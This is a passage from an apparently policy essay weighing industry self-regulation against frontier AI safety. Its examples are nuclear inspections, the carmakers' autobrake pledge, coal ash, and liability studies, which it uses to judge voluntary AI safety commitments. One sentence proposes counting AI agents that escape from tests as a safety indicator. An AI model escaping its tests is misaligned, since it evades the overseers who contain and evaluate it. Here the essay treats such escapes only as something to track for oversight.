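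INPO also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, even though INPO and the regulator had both been inspecting the plant for years. Outsiders can't easily judge how often INPO fails because it keeps its grades secret, arguing that this lets staff speak more freely. In 1985, a report commissioned by the industry recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the companies refused. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

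Self-policing has gone much worse where the regulator stepped back. The commission describes how American power companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash after political opposition had blocked regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency held off making rules, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary programme that let big investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

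### Cars: automatic brakes

Twenty carmakers promised in March 2016 to make automatic emergency braking, which slows a car when it is about to hit something, standard on nearly all their light vehicles for the American market. The deadline for most vehicles was the production year that began on 1 September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, reported the companies' progress every year.

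| Production year ending in August | Carmakers with the brakes on more than 95% of light vehicles |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

All 20 companies kept their promise to fit automatic emergency braking, but this doesn't show that the promise caused them to do it. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) lists Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo as the companies that finished three years early. These four sell expensive cars to people who will pay for new technology, and might well have fitted the system without the promise.

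The slowest companies are more informative. Five of the 20 still had automatic emergency brakes on fewer than half of their vehicles in 2020, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche fitted them to a much larger share in the final year. This rush just before the deadline suggests that the deadline mattered. The carmakers might have fitted the brakes eventually without the pledge, but it probably led them to do so sooner. Five AI companies similarly published their first safety frameworks around the Paris summit, which suggests that their deadline mattered too.

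The target was also fairly easy. According to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*, a car passed the test if it slowed by 10 mph from either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph from both. A car travelling at 25 mph could therefore hit the obstacle at 15 mph and still pass. Companies had until the production year starting in September 2025 to meet the target for the heaviest vehicles in the agreement. Three years earlier, Ford had fitted automatic brakes to 76% of its vehicles in that class, Stellantis to 34% and Mercedes-Benz to none, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*.

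Even weak automatic emergency braking can prevent many crashes and injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) expected automakers' voluntary promise to make it standard would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on how well earlier systems had worked.

Congress ordered a compulsory standard for automatic emergency braking in 2021, and the federal road safety regulator issued one in 2024. As issued, it requires that by September 2029 new cars be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The industry's main trade association sued to block it in January 2025, arguing that it was impractical with existing technology. The voluntary promise therefore put basic automatic braking on nearly every new car six years before the law's deadline, but companies that had made it resisted the much stricter standard.

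### Lawsuits and research spending

Liability can increase or reduce research, depending on how much it costs a company. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs in the early 1980s. An increase from low to moderate costs was associated with more research, but very high costs reduced it. For the average company in the study, liability raised research as a share of sales by about 15%.

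Suppose a company makes $10 million a year from ladders before it pays for lawsuits. If the lawsuits cost $4 million a year and a $1 million redesign would halve them, the company redesigns the ladder. If the lawsuits cost $30 million, halving them would still leave the company losing money, so it stops making ladders and has no reason to do the research. (These figures are invented.)

Galasso and Luo have found both effects in medicine. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they found that after American states limited how much patients could win from doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices, particularly in the fields where patients sued most often. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits probably have less reason to buy equipment that makes treatment safer.

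In medical implants, by contrast, liability discouraged innovation. Around 1990, Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material in them. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on its defense. Because it earned very little from implants, it stopped selling to the companies that made them, and other suppliers did the same. Galasso and Luo show in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patents for implants then fell sharply compared with those for other devices. Congress gave material suppliers special protection from liability in 1998.

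The implant case suggests a limit to Tsoy's result that moving liability between an AI provider and its customers changes only the fees. That may be true when the two companies can agree on a price for the risk, but DuPont chose to leave the market instead. An AI developer facing huge claims over medical uses of its model could likewise ban those uses rather than make them safer. This would improve safety only if people didn't turn to a worse model.

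These studies mostly count research or patents of every kind, so they don't show how much of the extra work made products safer. Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) is an exception. In late 2009, news spread that some American hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during CT scans. Manufacturers responded by developing more technology to reduce the dose. Hospitals and patients had become more worried about radiation, so safer scanners were easier to sell. Publicity may have worked similarly in the chatbot cases.

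Regulation can also increase research spending, though the extra research may not be useful. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) followed American manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's cost of complying with pollution rules rose by 10%, its research spending later rose by about 1.5%. But the paper found little evidence that the industries produced more patents. Companies may have used the money to adapt their factories to the rules, which can be valuable without leading to an invention, or they may have got less for it. If AI companies' research budgets rose similarly after a safety law, that would be weak evidence that their models had become safer.

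### How frontier AI compares

| | Can outsiders measure the outcome? | Can rivals see a breach? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Yes, but the codes set no targets | Rarely, because companies assessed themselves | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
| Nuclear inspections | Yes, through shutdowns and radiation | Yes, in private | The regulator can close the plant |
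| Automatic brakes | Yes, by counting cars | Yes, in public | Bad publicity and perhaps a stricter law |
| Product liability | Often, once people are hurt | Sometimes, through court cases | Damages |
| Frontier AI | For everyday errors, partly; for catastrophic risk, no | A missing document, yes; a skipped test, rarely | None for the 2026 accord; up to $1 million per violation in California and 3% of revenue in the EU |

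Measurement may be the most urgent problem. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and frontier AI is currently one of them. They could show that Responsible Care's members were lagging only because the law made every large plant, member or not, report its emissions. Audited figures on how much computing each AI company devotes to safety, or how long it tests its models, would give researchers similar data.

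Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, as was also true in nuclear power. INPO and the nuclear regulator tracked smaller events, such as emergency shutdowns, that showed whether a plant was well run. AI companies could similarly count the agents that escape from tests or the alarms that staff ignore. A company might reduce these numbers by looking less hard for such events, so someone outside the company would have to check them.

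Letting rivals inspect each other would be much harder in AI than it was in nuclear power. Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, and their reactors used a small number of well-known designs, so an engineer on loan from another company was unlikely to steal anything valuable. OpenAI engineers who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to build a better model. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that oil companies also worried about trade secrets and feared that cooperating would break antitrust law. Permanent inspectors who would not be returning to jobs at a rival would avoid some of these problems.

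AI companies also have only a partial stake in each other's safety. A disaster involving any frontier model could bring strict rules for all of them, but a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic the same week. Unless an accident is serious enough to frighten people away from AI altogether, a company may gain from a rival's carelessness and have little reason to help prevent it.

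The United States has no AI equivalent of its nuclear regulator, because frontier developers don't need a licence that someone could revoke. The European Commission can restrict a model, and California's AB 1 would let the state order a company to suspend one. Without such a power behind it, an American AI industry body like INPO could find serious problems at a company, as INPO did at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1984, and still be writing letters about them years later. Han and colleagues' model likewise depends on a punishment that takes effect while the race is still on.

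The carmakers kept their promise even though they faced no formal penalty for breaking it, which is the best precedent for the voluntary approach. The promise set a deadline and a numerical target, anyone could check whether it was kept, and many customers wanted the product. The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks had most of these advantages. But a promise to hold back a finished model for another month of testing is expensive, hard for outsiders to verify and unwelcome to customers, so the pollution code is probably the better guide to how companies would treat it.
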